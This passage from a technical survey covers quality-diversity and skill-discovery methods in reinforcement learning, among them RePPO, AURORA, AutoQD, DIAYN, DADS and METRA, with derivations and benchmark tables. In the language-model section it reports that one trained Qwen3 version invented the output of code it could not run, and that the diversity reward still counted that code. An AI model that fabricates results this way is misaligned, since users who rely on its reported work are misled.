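Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement for descriptors that add up over an episode, such as the time each foot spends on the ground. Their method, Repulsive Population Policy Optimization (RePPO), adapts PPO, a standard algorithm that estimates the gradient of the return from recent episodes and limits how far each update changes the policy. If $m(s,a)$ is the contribution of one step to the descriptor, the gradient of $\tilde S$ for policy $k$ is exactly the gradient of its return under the reward

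$$\tilde r_k(s,a) = W_k\,r(s,a) + c_k\cdot m(s,a).$$

The vector $c_k$ points away from policies that behave similarly and perform well:

$$c_k = \sum_{i\ne k}\frac{2\sqrt{f_kf_i}}{\ell^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_k-b_i\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)(b_k-b_i).$$

If the other policies keep their left foot on the ground less than policy $k$ does, policy $k$ earns a small bonus for each step with that foot down. The bonus changes as the population changes. The weight on the task reward is

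$$W_k = 1-\frac12\sum_{i\ne k}\sqrt{\frac{f_i}{f_k}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_k-b_i\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

This weight can become negative, which rewards a policy for doing the task badly. For example, if eight other policies behave identically to policy $k$ and are equally good, $W_k=1-8/2=-3$. The problem comes from the bound, since improving a solution never lowers the Soft QD Score itself. The bound subtracts overlap for every pair of policies, which is far too much when many policies crowd together. Nine identical policies of quality $f$ should count as $f$, but the bound gives $9f-36f=-27f$. When the team used the exact weight to train a simulated humanoid, every run collapsed.

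RePPO therefore fixes $W_k$ at 1. It also caps the strength of the repulsion and computes it from only the nearest policies, usually eight. Each policy has one critic for the task and another for the descriptor. The algorithm updates all of these networks and stores no archive.

### Results on simulated robots

Hedayatian and colleagues trained 32 policies on each of four simulated robots, with foot contact as the descriptor. The baselines included PPGA, a differentiable method that uses PPO to estimate its gradients, and 32 PPO runs that differed only in seed. The team dropped policies that earned less than 10% of the best return on the task (25% for the four-legged Ant). They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which is 1 if all policies behave alike and equals the number of policies if all are far apart.

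Each entry gives the mean return of the remaining policies and then their Vendi Score, averaged over five runs of each method:

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePPO | 3,011; 1.8 | 4,419; 6.0 | 6,130; 6.4 | 4,035; 4.6 |
| DCRL-MAP-Elites | 1,174; 2.7 | 4,471; 5.6 | 4,263; 3.3 | 3,214; 5.2 |
| PPGA | 752; 1.2 | 2,659; 3.2 | 6,298; 3.0 | 2,608; 4.3 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | none remained | 1,972; 3.8 | 2,026; 1.4 | 1,391; 3.6 |
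| Separate PPO runs | 3,683; 1.1 | 9,125; 1.0 | 6,744; 1.3 | 6,191; 1.2 |

RePPO has the highest product of return and diversity on all four robots, although DCRL-MAP-Elites comes close on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. RePPO's policies are slower on average than those from separate PPO runs, and on HalfCheetah their average return is less than half as high. The gap is much smaller for the best policy in each population (9,536 against 10,185 on HalfCheetah).

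Some of the choices favour RePPO. The Vendi Score increases little when policies fill the space between distant behaviours, which archives do well, and the team recommends archives for exhaustive coverage. The team set the higher threshold for Ant after inspecting the archives and finding many policies that stood nearly still with different legs in the air. Excluding these policies makes sense, but without a threshold the archives of DCRL-MAP-Elites and PPGA were far more diverse than RePPO's population.

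In further tests on Humanoid, with three runs per setting, both diversity and mean return depended on the repulsion. Raising its cap from 0.1 to 1 increased the Vendi Score from 3.9 to 6.3 without lowering the mean return. Raising the cap to 8 increased diversity only slightly more, and the mean return fell to 4,691. Widening the kernel from $\ell^2=0.02$ to $0.5$ raised the Vendi Score from 4.8 to 6.8 but cut the mean return from 6,703 to 5,348. With the total number of steps fixed, increasing the number of policies from 8 to 64 raised the Vendi Score from 3.8 to 7.0, although the mean return was highest with 16 or 32.

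### Compute and policy size

On the robot tasks, all the methods used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. The main difference was how many policies they kept:

| | Policies kept | Training steps | Time on Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePPO | 32 | 2.05 billion | 5.3 h (RTX 4090) |
| Separate PPO runs | 32 | 2.05 billion | 5.3 h (RTX 4090) |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | up to 2,500 (10,000 on Ant) | 2.05 billion | 11.6 h (RTX 4090) |
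| PPGA | up to 2,500 (10,000 on Ant) | 2.74 billion | 3.5 h (A6000) |
| DCRL-MAP-Elites | up to 1,024 | 2.05 billion | not reported |

Times measured on different graphics cards are not directly comparable, so the number of steps per policy is more informative. RePPO used 64 million steps for each of its 32 policies, whereas DCRL-MAP-Elites used about 2 million per cell.

Storing these small networks takes little memory, since a thousand policies with 50,000 parameters each have 50 million parameters in total. RePPO's policies for Atari video games, which learn from the screen, have 1.69 million parameters each, so a thousand would have 1.69 billion. For the archive baseline, the Atari experiments therefore used RefQD, which saves memory by sharing all layers except the last across 1,000 cells.

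### Do gradients lead to the same solution?

The separate PPO runs are the most direct evidence that they can. On the four robots, up to 32 policies from different seeds amounted to between 1.0 and 1.3 distinct behaviours. Random initial parameters added almost no variety, at least in how the robots' feet touched the ground.

Separate PPO runs are less prone to converge on the same behaviour when several solutions are equally good. In the Atari games Asterix and Ms. Pac-Man, eight runs produced the equivalent of 2.5 and 2.3 distinct behaviours, respectively. The team attributes this to the symmetry of the games, which makes left and right equally rewarding. RePPO raised these figures to 4.0 and 3.4 with little or no loss of mean game score. RefQD's archive was slightly more diverse on Ms. Pac-Man, at 3.7, but its policies scored 474 on average, compared with 2,088 for RePPO.

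In Seaquest, a submarine game, all 40 policies from separate PPO runs converged on patrolling near the sea floor. In four of RePPO's five populations, the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored all 40. As in Monster-Hunt, these runs are too few to rule out that ordinary training sometimes finds the better strategy.

Gradients can also help a search diversify. Faldor and colleagues added up how much each source of offspring improved the archive. Random mutation contributed more in DCRL-MAP-Elites than in PGA-MAP-Elites, even though both used the same mutation procedure, probably because the conditioned gradients left better parents in many different cells.

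### Language models that differ in style

Hedayatian and colleagues also used RePPO to train five versions each of two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, to solve mathematics problems. Each version was an adapter, a small set of weights added to the fixed model, with 35 million parameters for Qwen3 and 62 million for Granite. Training all five took about 100 GPU-hours for Qwen3 and 320 for Granite. The descriptor measured how much code, self-checking, mathematical notation and list formatting a correct solution contained.

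| | Correct answers | Vendi Score | Author identified from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, separate PPO runs | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, separate PPO runs | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified which of the five versions wrote a solution; guessing would be right 20% of the time. Prompting the original models for different styles produced Vendi Scores of at most 1.11 and lowered their accuracy.

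The versions differed mainly in presentation. On a problem about seating two boys next to each other, all of them treated the boys as a single block. One version of Qwen3 added Python code to 92% of its solutions, usually after solving the problem in prose. It could not run the code, so it made up the output, which matched what the code would print only about half the time. The descriptor still counted the code if the final answer was correct.

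## Learning the dimensions along which behaviour is compared

Every search described so far compares policies by a descriptor that a person chose, such as foot contact or final position. RePPO also takes its descriptor as given, and Hedayatian and colleagues treat learning one as a separate problem. A hand-made descriptor can group together strategies that differ in ways it leaves out, as with the Hanabi players, and the person who chose it may never notice.

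For example, if the third row is deleted from the grid with the block in the middle, the routes over and under the block become mirror images, each with six moves and a return of 10. If the descriptor is path length, the two routes share a cell, and the archive keeps only the one that the search found first. In the original grid, the routes take six and eight moves, so the archive would keep both, and a test there would not reveal the problem.

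### AURORA: a descriptor from an autoencoder

*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) presents AURORA, an algorithm that learns its descriptor from recordings of what a robot does. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses a recording into a few numbers, called the code, and the decoder produces an approximation of the recording from the code. Training reduces the difference between the recording and the approximation, so the code comes to hold the information most useful for rebuilding the recording.

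The search runs as follows:

1. Run a batch of random policies and record data from each episode, such as a camera image of the final scene or the path of an object.
2. Encode each recording and use the code as the policy's descriptor. Store the policy if its code is further than a threshold $d_{\min}$ from that of its nearest neighbour in the archive.
3. Mutate stored policies, run the offspring, and add them in the same way.
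4. After 10 rounds, train the autoencoder on the recordings of all stored policies. Train it again after rounds 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, without resetting it.
5. After each training, recompute the code of every stored policy. Then take all the policies out of the archive and try to add them again.

Retraining the autoencoder changes the distances between policies even when the policies stay the same. Training measures only how well the autoencoder rebuilds recordings, so the scale of the code is arbitrary. If the encoder doubles every code and the decoder halves it again, the rebuilt recordings are identical but all distances are twice as large. With a threshold of 0.5, two policies at a distance of 0.4 would be too similar before this change but different enough after it, when their distance is 0.8. New recordings also change what the code has to represent. For instance, once some robots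 have rolled over, the code has to include their orientation, and the distance between policies that differ in orientation grows.

With a fixed threshold, the archive could therefore grow or shrink unpredictably. AURORA adjusts the threshold in every round to steer the number of stored policies $|C|$ towards a target $N$:

$$d_{\min} \leftarrow d_{\min}\,\big(1 + K(|C|-N)\big).$$

In one task the target was 10,000 policies and $K$ was 0.000005, so an archive of 12,000 policies would raise the threshold by 1% per round. Every ten rounds, the algorithm rebuilds the archive with the current threshold, which removes policies that are now too close together. An earlier version calculated the threshold from the volume that the codes occupied, but its archives became unstable when the code had more than four dimensions. Because the user sets the target, an archive of 10,000 policies does not show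 how many strategies the task has.

The user also chooses what to record. An image of the final scene, like the agent's final position, does not show which of the two routes round the block the agent took, so no encoder can separate them from that image. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) avoids this problem by giving AURORA the full sequence of states.

### AutoQD: a descriptor from occupancy

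Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from a policy's occupancy, which is how often it visits each combination of state and action on average. Later steps count for less:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, P(S_t=s, A_t=a \mid \pi).$$

In the mirrored grid, the two routes share no combination of cell and direction. Even at the start, the agent goes up on one route and down on the other. Occupancy therefore distinguishes the routes even though they have the same length.

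AutoQD measures how far apart two occupancies are by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel $k$, a similarity between state-action pairs that is 1 for identical pairs and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one occupancy, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other. Suppose that all six moves of a route count equally and that $k$ is 0 for any two different pairs. Two draws from the same route match with probability 1/6, and draws from different routes never match, so $\text{MMD}^2 = 1/6 + 1/6 - 0 = 1/3$. For two policies that take the same route, it is 0.

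An archive needs coordinates as well as distances, so AutoQD gives each policy a vector, its embedding. It draws $D$ random waves over the space of states and actions and averages the height of each wave over the steps of $n$ episodes:

$$\phi_i(s,a) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\big(w_i\cdot(s,a)+\beta_i\big), \qquad \psi^\pi = \frac{1-\gamma}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\phi(s_t^j,a_t^j).$$

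The $w_i$ come from a normal distribution and the $\beta_i$ from a uniform one. The Euclidean distance between two policies' embeddings then approximates their MMD. The experiments used 100 waves and five episodes per policy.

A grid over 100 dimensions would have too many cells, so AutoQD reduces the embedding to four numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the stored policies vary most. It gives more weight to policies with higher returns. The algorithm then rescales each of the four numbers so that the middle 90% of policies lie between −1 and 1. It repeats the analysis five times during a search of 500 rounds.

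Hedayatian and Nikolaidis give a proof that the distance between two embeddings converges to the true MMD as the numbers of waves and episodes grow. The last step uses an inequality in the wrong direction, so the stated rate of convergence does not follow. The distance still converges, because any two non-negative numbers satisfy $(a-b)^2 \le |a^2-b^2|$ and the earlier steps bound the right-hand side. The guarantee applies only to the full 100-dimensional embeddings. Two policies that are far apart in that space can still share a cell after the reduction to four dimensions.

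### Asking people or pretrained models

Neither an autoencoder nor PCA has any information about which differences matter to people. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, obtain it by showing an evaluator three solutions and asking whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. If the answer is the second, training adjusts the codes $z$ to lower the loss

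$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between two codes and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the third solution is further from the first than the second is, by at least $m$. As the archive grows, the method collects answers about the new solutions and retrains.

Suppose the first policy goes over the block in six moves, the second hesitates and goes over it in eight, and the third goes under it in six. An evaluator who cares about the route will say that the second is more similar to the first than the third is. If the code contains only path length, the first policy is at distance 2 from the second and 0 from the third, so with a margin of 1 the loss is 3. Training can reduce the loss by giving weight to the side on which the agent passes, as long as the data about each policy include that side.

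*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method to four simulated robots. It reports that, with 25,000 triples of episodes, the learned descriptor matched the desired one much better than an autoencoder's code did. A program, rather than a person, answered the questions about the triples by comparing foot contact. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a descriptor somebody already had, but it does not test whether people would recognise an unfamiliar strategy.

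A pretrained model can also supply the descriptor. In their work on Soft Quality-Diversity, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis search for generated images of Tom Cruise that differ in age and hair length. They measure both with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. With CLIP, nobody has to write a program to measure hair length, though a person still has to choose it as a dimension. According to Grillotti and Cully, an older system called Innovation Engines used the labels that an image classifier assigned. It could not search for kinds of images that the classifier had no label for.

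### Learned and hand-made descriptors compared

Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with the same search using a hand-made descriptor, and ran each 20 times on three tasks. A wheeled robot explored a maze, a six-legged robot walked to different places, and an arm pushed a puck across a table. The hand-made descriptor was the final position of the robot or the puck. AURORA received a small image of the final scene in the first two tasks and the puck's whole path in the third.

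AURORA reached nearly as many final positions as the hand-made search in every task. In the puck task, its best solutions for each position used significantly more energy than those of the hand-made search, but the puck took more varied paths to the same position ($p < 2\times10^{-6}$ for both). Nothing in the hand-made search favoured keeping several paths to one position. In all three tasks, AURORA's recordings contained enough information to work out the final position, so the experiment does not show what happens when the recording lacks important information.

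*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) likewise reports only a very small loss of performance when AURORA replaces the hand-made descriptor of MAP-Elites. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis got much worse results from AURORA when they compared it with AutoQD on six simulated robots, with three seeds each. They sorted the policies from each search into a common grid based on hand-made descriptors, which recorded foot contact for every robot except Swimmer. Each entry gives the QD-score in that grid, in units of 10,000, and then the Vendi Score:

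| | AutoQD | Hand-made descriptor | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361; 72.4 | 183; 39.5 | 5.6; 1.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1; 12.2 | 1.8; 1.6 | 3.0; 2.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8; 5.3 | 24.9; 3.4 | 11.4; 5.8 |
| Hopper | 1.8; 4.5 | 1.2; 2.9 | 1.1; 2.7 |
| Swimmer | 21.3; 16.9 | 11.1; 4.7 | 8.1; 6.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.4; 8.4 | 11.4; 10.2 | 7.7; 2.5 |

AutoQD has the highest QD-score on every robot, even though the hand-made search used the same descriptors as the common grid. The size of the archives probably explains part of this. Each archive had ten intervals per dimension, so AutoQD could store 10,000 policies, while the hand-made archive could store 100 on robots with two feet and 10 on the one-legged Hopper. The common grid must have been finer than the hand-made archive, because AutoQD filled 332 of its cells on BipedalWalker, and every extra filled cell adds to the QD-score. SMERL,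 another baseline, rewards behaviour from which a second network can infer a policy's label. It trained only ten policies, so the same bias works against it.

The comparison of descriptors is fairest on Ant, because the robot's four feet give the hand-made archive 10,000 cells, the same number as AutoQD's. AutoQD still scores about twice as high there. Its lead in the Vendi Score is harder to interpret, because that score compares policies using the same kind of embedding as AutoQD, although with a separate set of random waves.

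AURORA's low scores may come partly from its recordings, which contained only the last state of each episode. A version that encoded a sequence of states had a higher QD-score on all six robots, though the gain on HalfCheetah was negligible.

The search algorithm also matters. PGA-MAP-Elites with hand-made descriptors filled more cells of the common grid than AutoQD did on HalfCheetah (368 against 238), Walker2d (320 against 157) and Hopper (18 against 12). It filled fewer on the other three robots, most clearly on Ant (185 against 2,046).

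### How people recognised unexpected strategies

In some of AURORA's runs, the six-legged robot learned to roll onto its back. Neither the hand-made descriptor, which recorded only where the robot ended up, nor the performance measure, which depended only on the direction it faced, captured this. Grillotti and Cully identified the behaviour by measuring how far each robot's body was tilted at the end of the episode and sorting the angles into a 16 × 16 grid. When MAP-Elites found a six-legged robot walking on its elbows, a solution in a supposedly impossible cell had revealed the gait. The dimensions of AURORA's code have no predefined physical meaning that would make a cell look impossible, so the team had to think of measuring tilt.

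Hedayatian and Nikolaidis looked for unexpected behaviour by watching policies from an archive. From the best 20%, they took the best policy and repeatedly added the one furthest from those already chosen, until they had ten. They then picked the ones that looked most different. On BipedalWalker, one policy sat on its back leg and crawled with its front leg, while another stood tall and hardly bent its legs. On HalfCheetah, they saw many varied but slow policies that slid along close to the ground with small, rapid leg movements.

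In both cases the search stored the behaviour and a person identified it afterwards. A strategy could remain unnoticed in the archive if it looks ordinary on video and differs in something nobody measures.

### Differences that a learned descriptor can lose

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis present AutoQD as a step towards open-ended learning, in which a search keeps finding behaviours that nobody specified. Ding and colleagues object that descriptors learned without human guidance often capture the overall variance in the current solutions, which may not be the kind of diversity that leads to new and better ones.

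A rare difference contributes little variance. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 policies whose speeds have a variance of 1. Ten of them pass under the block and the rest go over it. If the routes are a distance $d=3$ apart in the embedding, regardless of speed, and a share $p$ of policies takes the lower one, the route contributes a variance of

$$p(1-p)\,d^2 = 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 9 \approx 0.09.$$

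PCA with one dimension would keep speed and discard the route. The ten policies that go underneath would then share cells with equally fast policies that go over the top, and could be replaced by them. If half the policies went underneath, the route would contribute a variance of 2.25 and PCA would keep it instead of speed. The descriptor therefore protects the second route only once it is common, although the archive is meant to protect rare behaviour.

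AutoQD and AURORA can also miss small differences in behaviour. AutoQD sets the width of its kernel to the square root of the number of state and action variables, which is 5 for a robot with 25 variables. Two policies that keep the robot still but differ by 1 in a single variable then have an MMD of about 0.2, out of a maximum of about 1.4. In AURORA, a change in leg position that alters twelve of an image's 12,288 numbers affects only 0.1% of what the autoencoder has to reconstruct.

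Milder losses of this kind occurred in the experiments. With a two-dimensional code, AURORA's six-legged robots reached varied positions but ended in significantly fewer orientations than with larger codes. On Walker2d, AutoQD concentrated on movements of the lowest joints, and none of its policies seemed to walk with large steps. On HalfCheetah, AutoQD's policies had a mean return of 903, compared with 2,526 for policies found with the hand-made descriptor. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that stable behaviours such as sliding are easy to find early, and that four dimensions may then describe only variants of these behaviours.

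AutoQD's preference for policies with high returns could make this worse by emphasising variants of a mediocre early strategy. On Walker2d, however, removing the preference did not significantly change the Vendi Score, which averaged 8.4 with it and 7.7 without it over eight seeds ($p > 0.7$).

### Attempts to keep these differences

Retraining lets the descriptor change as the search finds new behaviour. This helps AURORA, whose coverage on the six-legged robot fell significantly when the encoder updates were too far apart. But a rare policy has to survive until the next update, and even then the encoder may not represent it.

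A descriptor with more dimensions can capture less common differences in behaviour. On BipedalWalker, increasing AutoQD's descriptor from one dimension to four raised both the QD-score and the Vendi Score but lowered the mean return. Six dimensions would increase the grid from 10,000 cells to a million. AURORA has no grid, but its archive has a fixed target size, so policies still compete for places.

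Grillotti and Cully also tried choosing parents whose recordings the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, which directs the search towards behaviour that the code does not yet describe. After 1,000 rounds, this had reached significantly more positions than choosing parents at random, both in the maze and with the six-legged robot. However, coverage with the six-legged robot dropped after 5,000 rounds. They suspect that the archive filled with outliers, which made the autoencoder worse.

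AutoQD depends less on the behaviours already found, because it fixes its random waves in advance. A new behaviour can change the embedding as soon as a policy shows it, whereas an autoencoder may give it the same code as a behaviour already found. AutoQD's weak point is PCA, which can still discard the direction in which the new behaviour differs. The number of waves seems to matter little, since 10 worked about as well as 100 on BipedalWalker.

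Guidance about which differences matter can keep rare or small ones from being lost, but it makes the search somewhat less open-ended. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) steers AURORA towards behaviour that is useful for a later task. Ding and colleagues report that descriptors learned from similarity judgements outperformed unsupervised ones on benchmarks in robotics and reinforcement learning, and matched hand-made ones. However, the evaluators can compare only solutions that the search has already produced.

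If two policies act identically in every state they visit, no descriptor based on recorded behaviour can separate them, even if they would act differently in other states. This is because their recordings and occupancies are the same. A person watching them would also see no difference.

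## Skill discovery: rewarding behaviour that identifies its label

Skill discovery trains a single policy network with an extra input, the label $z$, and rewards the policy for visiting states from which the label can be inferred. A skill is the policy's behaviour under one fixed label. Unlike the searches described so far, which compare policies by a descriptor that a person chose or a network learned, skill discovery uses no descriptor. The basic version also trains without a task reward.

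### Mutual information and the DIAYN reward

The entropy $H(Z)$ measures how uncertain an observer is about the label before seeing anything. With $N$ equally likely labels, it is $\log N$. The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the observer has seen one state. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ten equally likely labels have an entropy of $\log 10$, or about 2.30 nats. The mutual information is also 2.30 nats if every state reveals the label, and zero if the policy ignores the label.

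Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, turned this quantity into a reward. Their method, DIAYN, needs the probability $p(z\mid s)$ that the agent has label $z$ if it is in state $s$. Nobody knows this probability, so DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator $q(z\mid s)$, to estimate it. For any discriminator,

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(z\mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\log q(z\mid s)] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

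The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Leaving it out gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(S;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the reward for visiting state $s$ with label $z$. With ten equally likely labels, $p(z)=0.1$. If the discriminator gives the true label a probability of 10%, it does no better than chance, and the reward is 0. At 50% the reward is 1.61, and at 100% it is 2.30. If the discriminator favours another label and gives the true one only 1%, the reward is −2.30.

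Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a label at random and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Run the policy with this label and record the states it visits.
3. Compute the reward for each step from the current discriminator.
4. Update the policy to increase this reward, plus a small bonus for acting randomly.
5. Update the discriminator to predict the label from the recorded states.

Training is cooperative because both networks score higher when the skills are easy to tell apart. The bonus is the entropy of the policy's actions, weighted by 0.1. It is meant to push skills further apart, since a skill that acts randomly near another will sometimes enter the other's states.

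### Solutions that DIAYN found without the task reward

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on several standard tasks and looked at the task reward only after training. In mountain car, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, several skills solved the task in different ways. Most reversed first to gather speed, while others drove forwards, rolled back and drove forwards again. In another task, the skills kept a pole upright at different positions along a track, some of them swinging back and forth.

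On simulated robots, the skills included running, hopping, flipping and falling over. Some Hopper skills earned a task reward of at least 1,000, while ordinary algorithms trained on that reward reach 1,000 to 3,000. The Ant robot walked in curves but never ran straight ahead, and none of its skills earned more than 1,000, roughly what it gets for doing nothing. The random seed made little difference, and the range of task rewards widened in much the same way in five runs on the two simpler tasks.

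DIAYN keeps all labels equally likely. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), also learns how often to use each label. When the DIAYN team added this to their method with 50 labels, the effective number of skills, $e^{H(Z)}$, fell about tenfold. They blame a feedback loop in which the algorithm samples recognisable skills more often, so the others get no training.

### Why the reward ignores distance

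Suppose ten skills each end at a different point on a line. If the points are ten metres apart, a good discriminator identifies each label with near certainty, and the reward for every step there is 2.30. If they are one centimetre apart, the reward is still 2.30, as long as the discriminator can measure the positions precisely enough.

Random actions increase the distance needed to tell skills apart, but only in proportion to the noise. If noise spreads each skill's position with a standard deviation of one millimetre, a discriminator that picks the nearest point confuses neighbours one centimetre apart less than once in a million measurements. Moving the skills further apart would improve its accuracy by almost nothing.

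*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi et al., 2022) points out that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, including one that shrinks all distances. The objective therefore has infinitely many optima, and training tends to find one that is easy to reach. In the paper's tests with continuous labels, DIAYN's Ant only took up different postures on the spot. The Ant did walk in the original DIAYN experiments, which used discrete labels, so DIAYN tends to learn static skills but does not always do so.

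A common remedy is to give the discriminator only the robot's horizontal position. The robot then has to move for its skills to be told apart, but a person has again chosen which differences count, as with a hand-made descriptor.

### DADS: identifying a skill by its transitions

DIAYN's discriminator predicts the label from one state at a time. Suppose episodes no longer end at the goal and two skills circle the block in the grid in opposite directions. Both visit the same fourteen cells equally often, so a single cell gives no information about the label and the DIAYN reward is zero.

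Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, use transitions instead. Their method, DADS, maximises the information that the label gives about the next state $s'$ when the current state is known:

$$I(s';z\mid s) = H(s'\mid s) - H(s'\mid s,z).$$

The first term rewards variety across skills, and the second rewards each skill for being predictable. DADS trains a model $q(s'\mid s,z)$ to predict the next state and compares its prediction for the actual label with its average over $L$ labels drawn at random:

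$$r = \log \frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s'\mid s,z_i)}.$$

For the two circling skills, the model gives the actual next cell a probability of 1 under the true label and 0 under the other. The average over both labels is 1/2, so the reward at every step is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

DADS taught a simulated humanoid to walk in different directions. HalfCheetah learned several ways of running but not the flips it had learned with DIAYN, because a flip's landing is hard to predict. Ant's paths varied much less between repetitions of the same skill than they had with DIAYN. This consistency helped when Sharma and colleagues trained a second policy to steer Ant to a target by choosing among its skills, which worked with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills. Both methods were helped by comparing skills only by horizontal position.

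DADS can also plan with its model of what each skill does, without further training. When the only reward was for reaching the target, DADS reached targets up to about 20 metres away, whereas an agent trained to walk to given targets failed. But DADS still maximises mutual information, so small movements can score as well as large ones.

### LSD, CSD and METRA: rewarding separation

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), the method that Park, Choi and colleagues propose, starts from the reward that VIC gives for the last state of an episode. Let $\phi(s)$ be a learned code for state $s$ and let $\Delta = \phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)$ be the change in the code over the episode. If the discriminator is a normal distribution centred on $\Delta$, its log-probability for a continuous label $z$ is, up to terms that do not depend on $\Delta$,

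$$-\tfrac12\lVert z-\Delta\rVert^2 = \Delta\cdot z - \tfrac12\lVert \Delta\rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

The first term on the right rewards movement in the direction of the label, and the second penalises large movements. LSD drops the second. The encoder could then increase the reward without limit by inflating the code, so LSD also requires that two codes never be further apart than the states themselves:

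$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))\cdot z\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert \le \lVert x-y\rVert.$$

Suppose two skills with labels +1 and −1 move in opposite directions along a line, and the code is the position in metres. Each receives a reward of 0.005 if they end one centimetre apart and 5 if they end ten metres apart. With a perfect discriminator, each would receive $\log 2$ in both cases.

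The result depends on how one measures distance. LSD uses the straight-line distance between states, which means little for camera images. CSD (controllability-aware skill discovery) gives more weight to changes that are hard for the agent to make. METRA uses the fewest steps needed to get from one state to another. In the grid with the block, the middle cells of the top and bottom rows are three cells apart in a straight line, but the agent needs seven moves to get between them.

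Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, derive their objective by replacing the KL divergence in mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. After simplification, the agent's reward for each step is the same as LSD's:

$$r = (\phi(s')-\phi(s))\cdot z, \qquad \lVert\phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert\le 1.$$

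The constraint applies to every pair of neighbouring states. The paper reports the first varied walking skills learned from images alone on a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

The METRA paper compares its method to principal component analysis. METRA has a weakness similar to AutoQD's. A two-dimensional code captures the differences that take the most steps to cross, such as where the robot walks. It can ignore leg positions, even if two gaits that differ in them would count as different strategies.

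Newer methods continue to change how distance is measured. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) describes LGSD, which turns states into text and measures how different the descriptions are, so it favours differences that people have words for.

### Equal information, unequal exploration

Mutual information also ignores how much of the environment each skill covers. Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures*, compare two sets of four skills in a maze. In one set, each skill stays in a single cell of its own. In the other, each skill divides its time equally between two cells of its own. Because $I(S;Z)$ also equals $H(S)-H(S\mid Z)$, the two values are

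$$\log 4 - 0 = \log 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log 8 - \log 2 = \log 4.$$

The second set explores twice as many cells for the same mutual information. DIAYN's bonus for random actions favours the second set only slightly. On a ten-by-ten grid, a skill that stays in a corner by choosing at random between the two moves into the walls gets a bonus of about 0.07 per step, while one that moves at random over half the grid gets about 0.13. By comparison, the reward for being recognisable can reach 0.69 with two labels.

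Le Tolguenec and colleagues propose a method called LEADS that adds a direct incentive to explore. It estimates how often each skill will visit any given state. It then gives each skill a target state that the skill can reach but that the other skills and earlier versions of the policy have rarely visited. They compared it with the other methods in three mazes and on three simulated robot tasks, with six skills and five runs per method. The entries show average coverage as a percentage of the best coverage in any run on that task:

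| | Easy maze | U-shaped maze | Hard maze | Move an arm | Slide a puck | Turn an object with a finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 81 | 55 | 44 | 68 | 52 | 54 |
| LSD | 100 | 80 | 70 | 55 | 64 | 73 |
| CSD | 97 | 80 | 64 | 71 | 65 | 93 |
| METRA | 93 | 78 | 55 | 69 | 51 | 80 |
| LEADS | 100 | 96 | 91 | 89 | 91 | 82 |

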